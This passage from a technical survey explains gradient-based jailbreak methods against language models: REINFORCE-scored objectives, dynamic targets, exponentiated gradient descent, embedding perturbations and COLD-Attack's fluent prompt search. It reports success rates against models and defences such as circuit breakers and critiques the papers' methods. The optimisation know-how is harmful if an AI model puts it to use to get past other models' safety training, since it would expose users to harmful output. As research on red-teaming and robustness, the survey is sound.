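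A loss is called consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The affirmative loss is not consistent, so even a perfect search could end with a prompt that fails. A low ASR may reflect a badly chosen target rather than a robust model. Geisler and colleagues also expect developers to focus on suppressing the familiar affirmative openings, which would lower the measured ASR without removing other ways to comply.

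One remedy is to keep a fixed opening but choose it for the model under attack. AdvPrefix, a 2024 method, looks for openings that the model is fairly likely to produce and that usually lead to a full answer. When Geisler and colleagues gave GCG these openings as targets, its ASR on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 70%. Much of the difficulty of attacking that model was therefore due to the wording of the target.

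### Scoring whole replies with REINFORCE

Geisler and colleagues replace the target with a score for the reply. Let x be the prompt, y a possible reply, and R(y) a judge's score between 0 and 1 for whether y does what the request asks. The search maximises the expected score

J(x) = sum over all replies y of p(y | x) × R(y)

If the score equals the probability that the reply complies, then J(x) is the probability of getting a compliant reply. In the cake example, J is 0.06 for suffix A and 0.40 for suffix B, so B ranks higher under this objective.

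Nobody can add up all possible replies, and a gradient can't pass through the random choice of tokens. But the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

∇J(x) = average of R(y) × ∇log p(y | x), over replies y drawn from the model

The attacker can estimate this average by sampling a few replies, scoring them, and computing how the prompt affects the probability of each. The judge only has to supply a score, not a gradient. This is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. Reinforcement learning normally uses it to adjust a model's weights, but here only the prompt changes.

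With K sampled replies, the attack compares each score with the scores of the others:

wᵢ = R(yᵢ) − (0.1 + sum of the other replies' scores) / K

L(x) = −(w₁ log p(y₁ | x) + … + w_K log p(y_K | x))

Suppose three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are about 0.77, −0.17 and −0.30, so lowering L makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. If all three replies score 0, the constant 0.1 makes each weight about −0.03, and the search moves away from all of them. Without the constant, equal scores would give weights of zero, and the gradient would be zero too. The affirmative loss is a special case, with the target response as the only reply and a weight of 1.

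At the start of an attack almost every random reply is a refusal, so purely random sampling would provide little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four selected replies:

- a seed, usually the affirmative opening with the model's own continuation
- one random reply
- the greedy reply, which takes the most likely token at every position
- the most likely harmful reply found so far, once there is one

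This selection biases the estimate, and they acknowledge that the resulting loss is not strictly consistent either, but it proved essential in a test with GCG on Llama 3. Adding a random reply to the affirmative target left the ASR almost unchanged, at 36%. Adding the stored harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

In PGD, the new objective changes what happens around the projections:

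1. Round the mixtures to a real prompt and let the model reply to it.
2. Score the replies and compute their weights.
3. Hold the replies and weights fixed, and compute the gradient of L at the mixtures.
4. Take the gradient step and apply both projections as before.
5. Round the result and measure L on the new prompt.

The replies change from step to step, so the values of L are not directly comparable. To choose the best prompt, the search adds a large penalty to any prompt whose greedy reply is harmless.

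### Results and computing cost

Geisler and colleagues compared the two objectives on the 200 HarmBench requests, keeping the number of steps the same for each attack.

| Model | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 82% | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 84% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 22% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 69% | 35% | 73% |
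| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 94% | 86% | 95% |

The abstract reports a doubled ASR on Llama 3 and a rise from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model to disrupt harmful output. Both results are for GCG. PGD's ASR rose by 12 percentage points on Llama 3, and the paper reports no PGD result against circuit breakers. On Llama 2, PGD gained ten requests out of 200, with a standard error of about eight requests, so the gain could be due to chance. Its gains on the two Gemma models are much too large to be explained by chance.

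With the ordinary affirmative seed, REINFORCE raised GCG's ASR against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The 50% figure was obtained by using harmful replies from earlier successful attacks on the undefended model as seeds, and it covers only requests for which such an attack had succeeded. An appendix gives a better comparison, with AdvPrefix openings as seeds, and the paper does not mark this result as covering a subset. REINFORCE reached 48% there, compared with 14% for the ordinary loss with the same openings, so it helps considerably against this defence even when both objectives have good openings. On undefended Llama 3, the same comparison gives 81% for REINFORCE and 70% for the ordinary loss.

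GCG may gain more than PGD because it can use the new loss to choose among hundreds of candidate swaps. On Llama 3, GCG did well when it shortlisted swaps with the affirmative gradient and used REINFORCE only to select the best one. Even random swaps with REINFORCE selection clearly beat ordinary GCG. PGD produces only one new prompt per step, so it depends much more on the gradient.

The search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. For PGD, a smaller judge scored replies during the search and a different judge determined the final ASR. On Gemma 1.1 2B with the affirmative target, the search judge rated 66% of attacks successful and the final judge 58%, based on the first 128 tokens. With REINFORCE, the figures were 96% and 70%. The wider gap suggests that some prompts satisfied only the search judge. For GCG, the same judge served both purposes, so this comparison is not possible. Geisler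 and colleagues found no systematic errors in their sample of replies, but the PGD figures are the stricter test.

REINFORCE multiplied the computation for an average PGD step by 33.3 and for a GCG step by 9.4, which reduces PGD's thirteenfold advantage in computation over GCG to less than fourfold. The increase is larger for PGD because ordinary PGD generates no replies, whereas REINFORCE generates up to 128 tokens one after another, several times per step. GCG already spends most of its time testing token swaps, so generating replies adds proportionately less. Even so, one GCG step on Llama 3 went from 1.3 seconds to as much as 13.2 seconds when the replies were long and harmful.

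The table therefore compares the attacks at equal numbers of steps, not equal computation. In a separate comparison by running time on Llama 3, both REINFORCE attacks did better than ordinary GCG over most of the time range. Ordinary PGD was not included, so we don't know how much of the REINFORCE version's gain it could have matched by running longer on the old target.

### Targets taken from the model's own replies

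Another approach still computes the loss on an opening but changes that opening during the search. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) sample between 30 and 100 replies to the current prompt and ask GPT-4o to rate them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the highest-rated reply that is harmful enough become the next target. They sample again after at most ten optimisation steps, usually with a method adapted from COLD-Attack. If the cake model occasionally begins "Plum cake starts with butter", the search can make that opening more likely instead of targeting "Sure". They also lengthen the suffix when progress stalls.

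Xiu and colleagues compared this attack with others on 100 AdvBench requests, allowing each method 300 optimisation steps. Their own method had an average ASR of 98.8% across four models, compared with 52.5% for REINFORCE and 47% for COLD-Attack. REINFORCE beat plain GCG by 27 to 45 points on Vicuna, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, which independently supports Geisler and colleagues' findings. On Llama 3, however, it reached only 27% against GCG's 42%, the reverse of their result.

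With no limit on the number of rounds, the attack succeeded on every request for all 40 open-weight models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. These included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which took the most rounds on average. The success rule is generous because a request counts as broken if any reply scored during the attack passes, and the attack uses the same GPT-4o ratings to choose targets and judge success. The score weights harmfulness at 0.4 and each of the other four ratings at 0.15, and the pass mark is 0.6, so a completely harmless reply with full marks on the other four would pass.

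The equal step limit also doesn't account for the computation used in sampling, and it gave COLD-Attack fewer steps than its default of 2,000. Running times on Llama 3 are a fairer comparison of compute. The new attack took 3.7 hours, COLD-Attack 1.7 hours and GCG 16.1 hours. Following the model's own replies looks sound, but a fair estimate of its advantage would need a separate judge and a fixed number of scored replies for every method.

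### Exponentiated gradient descent

Changing the objective leaves PGD's update intact. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* does the opposite: it keeps the affirmative target and replaces the update. If a position gives token i the weight qᵢ, the gradient is gᵢ and the step size is η, the new weight is

pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. The exponential is positive, and dividing by Z makes the weights sum to 1, so the result is always on the simplex.

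Take the earlier mixture of tea, cake and plum, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the gradient (0.2, −0.8, 0.6) and a step size of 0.5. The numerators are about 0.452, 0.448 and 0.148. Dividing by their sum, 1.048, gives about

(0.43, 0.43, 0.14)

PGD's simplex projection gave (0.35, 0.65, 0). Exponentiated gradient descent keeps all three tokens, and before rounding "tea" is still slightly ahead of "cake", so the discrete prompt would not change yet. If the gradient stayed the same for ten steps, its mixture would become about (0.011, 0.988, 0.001), whereas the simplex projection would reach "cake" alone in three. This shows that PGD can discard tokens completely, but not that it is faster, because the same step size has a different effect in each method.

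Both updates minimise the same kind of expression over the simplex:

η × (g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + …) + D(p, q)

The first part favours tokens that should lower the loss, and D penalises moving far from the current mixture. For PGD's gradient step and simplex projection, D is half the squared distance. For exponentiated gradient descent, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). As pᵢ approaches zero, the slope of its term goes to minus infinity, so restoring a little weight always lowers the total, and every token that starts with some weight therefore keeps some.

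The mixtures can therefore stay spread over many tokens. Biswas and colleagues add two penalties meant to concentrate each mixture on a single token. The first is the negative logarithm of the largest weight, which does favour a single token. The second subtracts entropy from the minimised loss, which favours spreading the weight out, so the printed sign is wrong for the stated purpose. The largest weights did increase when they used both penalties, so either the first outweighed the second or the code uses the opposite sign.

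The paper also proves that the basic update converges if the loss is smooth and the step is small enough. The proof does not cover the version used in the experiments, which includes Adam. Convergence on mixtures also does not guarantee a good prompt after rounding, so the attack, like PGD, rounds after every step and keeps the best real prompt.

In the equal-step experiment described earlier, Biswas and colleagues compared exponentiated gradient descent with PGD, GCG and SoftPromptThreats, an embedding attack whose result they rounded to the nearest tokens. The table gives the ASR under the looser of their two harmfulness thresholds.

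| Model | Exponentiated gradient | Lead over PGD | Lead over GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | 12 points | 7 points |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 31.5% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Mistral v0.3 | 60% | 14 points | 10.5 points |
| Falcon Instruct | 50.5% | 25.5 points | 3 points |
| MPT Chat | 45.5% | 21 points | 2.5 points |

With 200 requests per model, the standard error of a difference is about four to five percentage points, so exponentiated gradient descent's leads over GCG on Falcon and MPT could easily be chance. Under the stricter threshold, GCG was ahead on MPT, 42% to 39%. But exponentiated gradient descent has a real advantage in speed, since for the same number of steps it was the fastest method and GCG was by far the slowest.

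The new attack's leads over PGD are larger but harder to interpret, because the reimplemented PGD may have been weaker than the original. The two attacks also differ in both their penalties and their updates, and the paper reports no success rate for the new attack without its penalties. Comparing the updates with the same penalties and tuning effort would show whether the multiplicative update itself helps.

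### Approximate projections

*K-PGD*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes a projection that requires less computation. The public copy is marked "under review", so its claims need more caution than those of an accepted paper. The manuscript uses the name PGD for a different method from that of Geisler and colleagues. The search moves a token's embedding against the gradient and then replaces it with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, without using mixtures or a simplex.

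Finding the nearest embedding exactly means comparing the moved vector with every token's embedding. K-PGD first groups the embeddings into clusters, each with a central vector. At every step it compares the moved vector with the central vectors, keeps the few closest clusters, and searches only their tokens. If 50,000 tokens are split into 200 equal clusters and two clusters are kept, each search takes 200 + 500 = 700 comparisons instead of 50,000.

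The search may miss the best token, but the size of each cluster limits the error. For example, if a discarded cluster has a centre with similarity 0.6 and a radius of 0.15, none of its tokens can exceed 0.75. Discarding it is safe if the search has already found a token with similarity 0.8. The paper uses such bounds to prove that the steps eventually become small, up to a limit set by the average error. This result also holds for a search that keeps rounding back to the same token, so the proof doesn't show whether the attack succeeds.

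The experiments attack GPT-2 as a text classifier and contain no jailbreaks. Clustering gave a higher success rate than plain PGD in all 11 settings but was slower in four. Plain PGD uses no clusters, yet its success rate rises from 61.5% to 93% across settings that are supposed to differ in the number of clusters. Some other factor must have changed too, which makes the reported gains unreliable.

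Even a perfect shortcut for the projection would save little computation on the models in the jailbreak experiments. In Llama 2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 entries, so comparing one vector with all 32,000 embeddings takes about 131 million multiplications. Running the model on a single token takes roughly 7 billion. The projection therefore takes less than 2% as much work as a forward pass, and its share is even smaller when the gradient computation is included.

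### Attacks that never return to text

An attacker who can feed vectors directly into a model has no need to find real tokens. Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, leave the prompt's text unchanged and add a perturbation δ to its embeddings. Each step is the same as in PGD on images:

δ ← clip(δ − η × sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

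The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry and clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. The loss is the cross-entropy on a chosen answer, with more weight on its first tokens.

In the paper's only example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B received the results of a maths test in which Marko scored 91, Milan 88 and Dusan 62. Asked who did best, the model correctly named Marko. After the perturbation, it named Milan, although the text of the question was the same. The paper reports no success rate and no value for ε, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often or how large a perturbation it needs.

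SoftPromptThreats searches for the embeddings of a suffix in a similar way. When Biswas and colleagues rounded its vectors to the nearest tokens, its ASR was between 6% and 30%, lower than that of every other method on all five models. The original attack has no rounding step, so these figures measure only the rounded prompts. Nothing in the search keeps the vectors close to real tokens, so a vector that works may be far from all of them. PGD and exponentiated gradient descent at least search a space whose corners are real tokens.

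An embedding attack requires the model's weights and control over the vectors that enter its first layer. Miljković and colleagues suggest that compromised software between the user and the model could provide this control. A normal chat window accepts only text, so users cannot enter the perturbation there. The method can test how an openly released model behaves when its inputs vary continuously, but its success rate is not directly comparable to those of attacks that must produce a prompt.

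## How COLD-Attack writes fluent prompts

PGD and GCG choose tokens for their effect on the model's reply, and the prompts they find are usually gibberish. COLD-Attack also scores each prompt for fluency. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced its search method for harmless writing tasks in which a language model's text had to meet several requirements at once. COLD stands for Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics. Lianhui Qin, the first author, later worked on COLD-Attack too.

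### COLD decoding

A language model writes from left to right, so it chooses each token without seeing the text that follows. This is a problem when the later text already exists. In "The _ has eight legs", an example from Qin and colleagues, the missing word depends on "eight legs", but the model has to pick it after reading only "The". The same problem arises when a model has to write the middle of a story from its beginning and end, or a sentence that contains a given list of words.

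COLD decoding adjusts all positions of the text together. An energy function E gives each text s a score that is low when the text meets the requirements, and the energy defines a probability for every possible text:

probability of s = exp(−E(s)) / Z

A text with an energy of 1 is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with an energy of 3. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum, but a search that only uses gradients doesn't need it, because Z is the same for every text and so doesn't affect the gradient.

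Since actual text has no gradient, COLD decoding works on logits. It stores one logit for each vocabulary token at each position, and a softmax turns these into a mixture of tokens. The procedure is:

1. Let the language model write a first version and store its logits.
2. Compute the energy of the current logits and its gradient.
3. Move the logits a short way against the gradient and add random noise.
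4. Repeat many times, gradually reducing the noise.
5. Convert the final logits into tokens, with the language model's help.

Qin and colleagues tested COLD decoding with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without extra training. In the story task, crowdworkers rated 200 bridging sentences on a five-point scale. COLD decoding scored 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for DeLorean, an earlier gradient method, and 2.70 for text written without regard to the ending. The lead over DeLorean is small, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

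The experiments also showed that extra requirements reduce fluency. When the text had to include given keywords, COLD decoding covered 94.5% of them, compared with 91% for NeuroLogic, a method designed for that task. But COLD's sentences had a higher perplexity (55 versus 29), and people rated them less fluent. In the story task, removing any one of three requirements improved the grammar score and slightly reduced coherence.

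Later work treats this as a general weakness of energy-based methods. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) proposes an alternative that works with actual tokens throughout. The method alternates between using gradients to sample tokens that would satisfy the constraint and having the language model write a new version with a bias towards those tokens. The paper reports a better balance between fluency and constraint satisfaction, with less computation.

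### Adding attack success

Guo and colleagues define a controllable attack as a text s that passes a list of yes-or-no tests:

find s such that c₁(s) = 1, c₂(s) = 1, …, cₘ(s) = 1

Here c₁ tests whether the attack succeeds and c₂ whether the text is fluent. The other constraints can require a certain meaning, mood or set of words. Without c₁, this is the problem of writing text under constraints, which researchers had already studied for years. COLD-Attack therefore keeps COLD decoding and adds an energy for attack success.

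A yes-or-no test gives a search nothing to follow, because its value stays the same until it suddenly changes. The search replaces each test with a differentiable energy and minimises a weighted sum:

E = λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λₘEₘ

This sum allows trade-offs that the original tests do not. Suppose prompt A has an attack energy of 2 and a fluency energy of 3, while prompt B has 4 and 0.5. With equal weights, the totals are 5 and 4.5, so B is better because its total is lower. If the attack weight doubles, the totals become 7 and 8.5, and A is better. No choice of weights guarantees that a prompt will pass every test, and a search can produce fluent text that fails as a jailbreak. Guo and colleagues saw this trade-off on Llama 2, where raising the fluency weight reduced the success rate.

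### The four energies

As before, r is the request, s is the text the search produces, and t is the target response. zᵢ(v) is the logit of token v at position i.

**Attack success.** This energy is the affirmative-target loss that GCG and PGD also use:

E_att = −log p(t | prompt)

The prompt contains s and, in some settings, other text. Since the loss is the same, COLD-Attack inherits the weaknesses of a fixed opening.

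**Fluency.** At each position, the language model reads the preceding text and predicts the next token. The fluency energy is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the mixture stored at the position:

E_flu = −sum over positions i and tokens v of p(v | text before i) × log softmax(zᵢ)(v)

With the earlier vocabulary of tea, cake and plum, the model might predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at some position. If the stored mixture there is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the energy is 1.97. If the mixture equals the prediction, the energy is 0.80, the lowest possible value for this prediction.

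The energy is higher when a position has settled almost entirely on the model's most probable token. The mixture (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), for example, has an energy of 1.40 because it gives very little weight to two other tokens that have some probability under the model. Perplexity depends only on how probable the chosen tokens are, whereas the fluency energy favours mixtures that are as spread out as the model's own predictions. PGD's entropy projection, by contrast, is meant to push mixtures towards single tokens.

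If we treat the model's prediction as fixed, the gradient for each logit is the stored weight minus the predicted probability. For the stored weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the gradient is (−0.6, 0, 0.6), so a step against it raises the logit for "tea" and lowers the one for "plum".

**Semantic similarity.** A reworded request should keep its meaning. COLD-Attack averages the embeddings of all tokens in the new text, does the same for the original request, and compares the averages:

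E_sim = −cos(average embedding of s, average embedding of r)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the energy is lowest, at −1, when the directions match. Each vector is an average of the model's stored token embeddings, which don't depend on the surrounding words, so word order has no effect on it. "The tea is in the cup" and "the cup is in the tea" contain the same words, so their energy is −1, apart from details such as capital letters. Adding "not" to a long sentence would also change the average only a little, although it reverses the meaning. The energy keeps the vocabulary close to the subject of the request, but it can't ensure that the new text asks for the same thing.

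**Keyword matching.** The lexical energy measures how well the text matches a list of words or phrases:

E_lex = −match(s, list)

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed the matching function in *Don't Take It Literally* to train text generators on imperfect examples. Ordinary cross-entropy compares two texts position by position, so a single inserted word can misalign everything after it. Their function compares each phrase in the list with every phrase of the same length in the generated text. If the list contains "plum", the search can place the word wherever it fits best. This helps control the mood of a prompt, for instance by including words such as "happy".

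COLD-Attack also uses keyword matching to keep refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", out of the attacker's text s. These phrases probably appear because the fluency energy favors text that the model is likely to generate, and a safety-trained model may continue a harmful request with an apology. Guo and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with an initial prompt in which an apology follows the request. Including the apology in the prompt could make the model more likely to refuse.

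To suppress a phrase, the energy has to rise when the phrase appears, so it needs the opposite sign:

E_lex = +match(s, refusal phrases)

The paper prints the version with the minus sign for both purposes and requires non-negative weights. Taken literally, the formula would fill the prompt with refusals. The text clearly describes suppression, so the error is probably only in the formula. Similarly, the 2022 paper defines the energy as minus a weighted sum of scores that are high for good text, but omits the minus sign in its task formulas.

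### Suffixes, paraphrases and bridges

Guo and colleagues combine these energies in three ways, depending on where the search may write.

In the suffix setting, the request stays as it is and s continues it. The energy is

E = λ₁E_att(r, s; t) + λ₂E_flu(r, s) + λ₃E_lex(s)

The lexical energy suppresses refusal phrases. There is no similarity energy, because the request is still in the prompt. For the plum cake recipe, s might become a sentence about who the recipe is for.

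In the paraphrase setting, s replaces the request:

E = λ₁E_att(s; t) + λ₂E_flu(s) + λ₃E_sim(s, r)

The original request now appears only in the similarity energy. Without that energy, the search could reach a low total energy by turning the request into a harmless one that the model would answer. The target response also names the original subject, which helps keep the prompt on topic. An attacker who wants a cheerful or anxious tone can add a lexical energy with words that suit it.

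The third setting places s between the request and a further instruction w, such as "Write the answer as a letter":

E = λ₁E_att(r, s, w; t) + λ₂E_flu(r, s, w) + λ₃E_lex(s)

Here s has to follow from the request and also lead into the instruction. This is the story-bridging task from 2022 with an attack energy added. The printed fluency formula compares each stored mixture with a prediction based on earlier text, so it needs an extension to take account of the fixed words in w. A natural choice is the future-token energy that Qin and colleagues used for their stories:

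E_future = −log p(w | r, s)

In "The _ has eight legs", suppose the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.2 after "The spider has" and 0.001 after "The cat has". "Eight" then contributes 1.6 to the energy for "spider" and 6.9 for "cat", so later words influence the choice of earlier ones. For the story task, the 2022 method also used a second language model that reads from right to left. COLD-Attack's list of energies does not include a right-to-left term.

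All of these settings rely on the search adjusting every position at once. One of two attacks from 2023 called AutoDAN also writes fluent suffixes, but it produces them one token at a time. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to impose a requirement on the whole text, such as keeping the meaning of a request.

### Langevin sampling

COLD-Attack lowers the combined energy by Langevin dynamics. Each step is

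z ← z − η∇E(z) + ε

Here η is the step size, and ε is random noise drawn separately for each logit from a normal distribution with mean zero. Without ε, the update would be ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose that the logits for tea, cake and plum at one position are (2.0, 1.5, 0.0), the gradient is (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) and the step size is 0.5. Gradient descent alone would give

(2.0, 1.5, 0.0) − 0.5 × (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) = (1.8, 1.75, −0.05)

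Without noise, "tea" would still be slightly ahead. If the noise is (−0.1, 0.2, 0.05), the result is (1.7, 1.95, 0.0), and "cake" moves ahead. Noise can just as easily put a worse token ahead, but later gradient steps tend to correct the mistake.

The search needs these random changes because gradient descent stops at the first low point it reaches, and a much better prompt may lie beyond a region of higher energy. Early in the run, the noise is strong enough to carry the logits across such regions. The noise then decreases in stages so that the search can settle at a low point. Qin and colleagues describe this as a transition from exploration to optimisation.

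Noise also compensates for a weakness of gradient steps on logits. If the loss has the gradient gᵢ with respect to the weight pᵢ, its gradient with respect to the corresponding logit is

pᵢ × (gᵢ − average of g, weighted by p)

This assumes a softmax at its ordinary temperature of 1. For the earlier mixture of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the gradient (0.2, −0.8, 0.6), the weighted average is −0.02, and the gradient for the logits is (0.11, −0.234, 0.124). A step of size 0.5 changes the mixture to about

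(0.47, 0.34, 0.19)

The change is smaller than in PGD or exponentiated gradient descent with the same numbers, but step sizes are not comparable across these methods. The factor pᵢ still matters, because the attack loss barely changes the logit of a token with a weight of 0.001, even if that token would be an excellent choice. The noise is equally strong for every logit, so it can raise the weight of such a token again. The fluency energy can do this too, since its gradient remains large for any token to which the model assigns a high probability.

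The falling noise also changes what the method samples. For small steps and a constant noise variance of σ², the logits eventually follow a distribution proportional to

exp(−2ηE / σ²)

If σ² equals 2η, this is the intended distribution, exp(−E), in which a sample with energy 1 is 7.4 times as likely as one with energy 3. Halving σ divides the variance by four and raises that ratio to e⁸, or about 3,000. COLD decoding reduces σ much further, so the last steps are almost pure gradient descent.

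The search therefore ends near a low point of the energy instead of drawing a fair sample from the original distribution. Qin and colleagues cite a proof that Langevin sampling reaches the correct distribution, but the proof also requires the step size to shrink, and they kept theirs constant. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) identify a more basic problem with text in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. They conclude that earlier gradient-based samplers all fail to sample correctly from their target distributions. Their corrected samplers produced more fluent text and followed the constraints better.

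*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) attributes much of the difficulty to the discreteness of text, since these samplers were designed for continuous variables. Its alternative, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adapted to text, also followed the constraints better than Langevin dynamics. An attacker needs only one working prompt, not a fair sample, but these results suggest that a better sampler might find prompts that are both more fluent and more effective.

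Some evidence also supports searching in continuous space. Qin and colleagues compared COLD decoding with Mix-and-Match, which proposes changes to actual tokens without using gradients, on the task of rewriting a story's ending. Mix-and-Match's endings stayed close to the originals and scored about 65 to 66 on an automatic measure of coherence, compared with 73 for COLD's. Mix-and-Match also used a much smaller language model, so the sampling method may not account for the whole difference.

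### Guided decoding

When the search ends, the simplest way to get text is to take the argmax at each position, as PGD does. For COLD-Attack, this text is often not fluent, because the other energies have pulled some logits away from what the language model would write.

Guided decoding gives the language model a say in the result. It builds the text from left to right and does the following at each position:

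1. The language model reads the text chosen so far and proposes its k most likely next tokens.
2. From those k tokens, the method selects the one with the highest logit from the search.

In symbols, if Vᵢ is the set of proposed tokens, the method chooses

sᵢ = the token v in Vᵢ with the largest zᵢ(v)

Suppose a text begins "Please bring me a" and the search has produced logits for three more positions. The language model proposes three tokens at a time.

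| Position | Highest logits from the search | Model's proposals | Plain argmax | Guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea 2.9, cup 2.7, plate 1.1 | cup, glass, plate | tea | cup |
| 2 | plum 2.0, of 1.6, the 0.3 | of, and, with | plum | of |
| 3 | tea 3.2, cake 2.5, plum 0.9 | tea, coffee, water | tea | tea |

Plain argmax gives "Please bring me a tea plum tea", while guided decoding gives "Please bring me a cup of tea". At the first position after "Please bring me a", "tea" has the highest logit but is not among the proposals, so guided decoding picks "cup". The proposals for the second position then depend on "cup", and those for the third on "cup of".

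The value of k sets the balance between the language model and the search. With k = 1, the language model alone determines the text. If k equals the size of the vocabulary, every token is a candidate and the result is plain argmax. Qin and colleagues tested values from 2 to 100 on the story task. The grammar rating fell steadily from 4.38 to 3.80 as k grew. The rating for how well the sentence led into the ending rose from 2.88 at k = 2 to 3.09 at k = 10, then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that poor fluency was by then obscuring the meaning.

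In some tasks, they also added the required keywords to the candidates. Otherwise, a keyword that the search had placed correctly could be dropped only because the model gave it a low probability there. An attack runs the same risk, since a token that matters for the jailbreak may also have a low probability.

### The gap between soft and decoded prompts

During the search, COLD-Attack computes the soft loss, which is the attack loss on mixtures of tokens. The hard loss is the loss on the final text, and it determines whether the target response is likely in practice. As with GBDA, the soft loss can be low while the hard loss is high.

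If the logits for "tea", "cake" and "plum" are (2.0, 1.5, 0.0), an ordinary softmax turns them into weights of about (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), and the model receives the three embeddings blended in those proportions. This blend might have a loss of 0.5, even though "tea" alone has a loss of 2.1 and "cake" a loss of 1.9.

A lower softmax temperature reduces this problem. The logits are divided by the temperature τ before the softmax:

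weights = softmax(z / τ)

Dividing the logits by a small temperature magnifies the differences between them. At τ = 0.1, the logits in the example become (20, 15, 0) and the weights about (0.993, 0.007, 0). The model's input is now very close to "tea", so the soft loss must be close to 2.1 if the loss changes smoothly. Guo and colleagues use a temperature low enough to make the vectors almost one-hot. They note that a higher temperature would reduce the soft loss further, but not necessarily the hard loss.

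A low temperature also makes the gradient less useful. The derivative of a token's weight p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p)/τ. For "tea", this is about 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.07 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, it is practically zero, because the same token keeps nearly all the weight when the logits change slightly. One remedy is to run the model on the sharp mixture but compute the gradient as if the temperature were higher. PEZ does something similar when it applies a gradient from rounded tokens to unrounded vectors.

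The low temperature is compatible with a fluency energy that favors spread-out mixtures, because the fluency energy applies an ordinary softmax to the same logits. The logits at one position can therefore give "tea" a weight of 57% in the fluency energy and more than 99% in the input to the model that computes the attack loss.

Guided decoding creates another gap, which temperature doesn't affect. Even if the mixtures are perfectly one-hot, the soft loss is the loss of the plain argmax text, not of the text that guided decoding produces. In the example above, the search would have measured the loss of "tea plum tea", while the finished prompt contains "cup of tea". The two may have very different effects on a model. This gap is a direct result of making the prompt fluent, and it is larger when the argmax tokens are unlikely in ordinary writing.

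In sample runs by Guo and colleagues, GCG reduced its attack loss to a very small value even when the target model had a system message. COLD-Attack reduced its loss much less, even without a system message, but it also had to minimise two other energies. Many of its prompts still worked, which Guo and colleagues attribute partly to the suppression of refusal phrases. They suspect that the high attack loss explains why COLD-Attack does worse on some models with a system message, and they suggest a decoding method closer to GCG, which would measure the hard loss directly.

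### How the search differs from PGD

COLD-Attack and PGD both run the target model on mixtures of tokens and use its gradients, but they differ in almost every other part of the search.

| | PGD | COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | Token weights on the probability simplex | Unrestricted logits |
| How the mixtures stay valid | Simplex projection | Softmax |
| How mixtures become close to one-hot | Sparse projection and entropy projection | Low softmax temperature |
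| How the search leaves a poor region | Restarts and cyclical settings | Random noise that decreases over time |
| Conversion to tokens | Argmax at every step | Guided decoding once, at the end |
| Objective | Loss on the target response | Weighted sum of several energies |

Logits can take any value, so noise can't push COLD-Attack outside the permitted region, and it needs no projection. Unlike PGD, however, it can't remove a token from the mixture completely, although at a low temperature the remaining weight is negligible.

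PGD also alternates between exploration and refinement. Geisler and colleagues repeatedly lower the step size along a smooth curve and then reset it to a high value, and they vary the strength of the entropy projection in the same way. PGD starts from a random point but adds no deliberate noise in its main loop.

A more consequential difference is that COLD-Attack converts its mixtures to text only after the search ends. This avoids the extra computation of PGD's test run at every step, but a good prompt may exist halfway through a run and be lost by the end, because the search never checks whether the mixtures would still work as text. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues run several searches for each request, decode all the results, and have GPT-4 choose the prompt whose reply best fulfils the request. PGD selects its prompt by the loss alone.

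Guided decoding may also make a COLD-Attack prompt more likely to produce the chosen tokens when someone types it in, because a language model usually proposes tokens that follow the tokeniser's normal divisions.

Geisler and colleagues mention that PGD's loss could also reward low perplexity, and they expected the variable prompt length to help with this, but their reported attack success rates don't test that version. In principle, PGD could also minimise COLD-Attack's energies, but the fluency energy would cause a problem because it contains the logarithm of every token's weight. PGD's projection sets most weights to exactly zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity. A perplexity penalty on the rounded prompt would avoid this when choosing the best prompt, but it would provide no gradient for the mixtures.

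## What the COLD-Attack experiments show

COLD-Attack converts its logits into text only after the search ends, so the finished prompt may work less well than the logits did. Guo and colleagues measured how often the finished prompts jailbreak a model, how fluent they are and how long they take to find. When the models had no system message, the prompts succeeded about as often as GCG's on most models and were far more fluent. With a system message, the success rate fell sharply on two of the three models tested.

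### The main experiment

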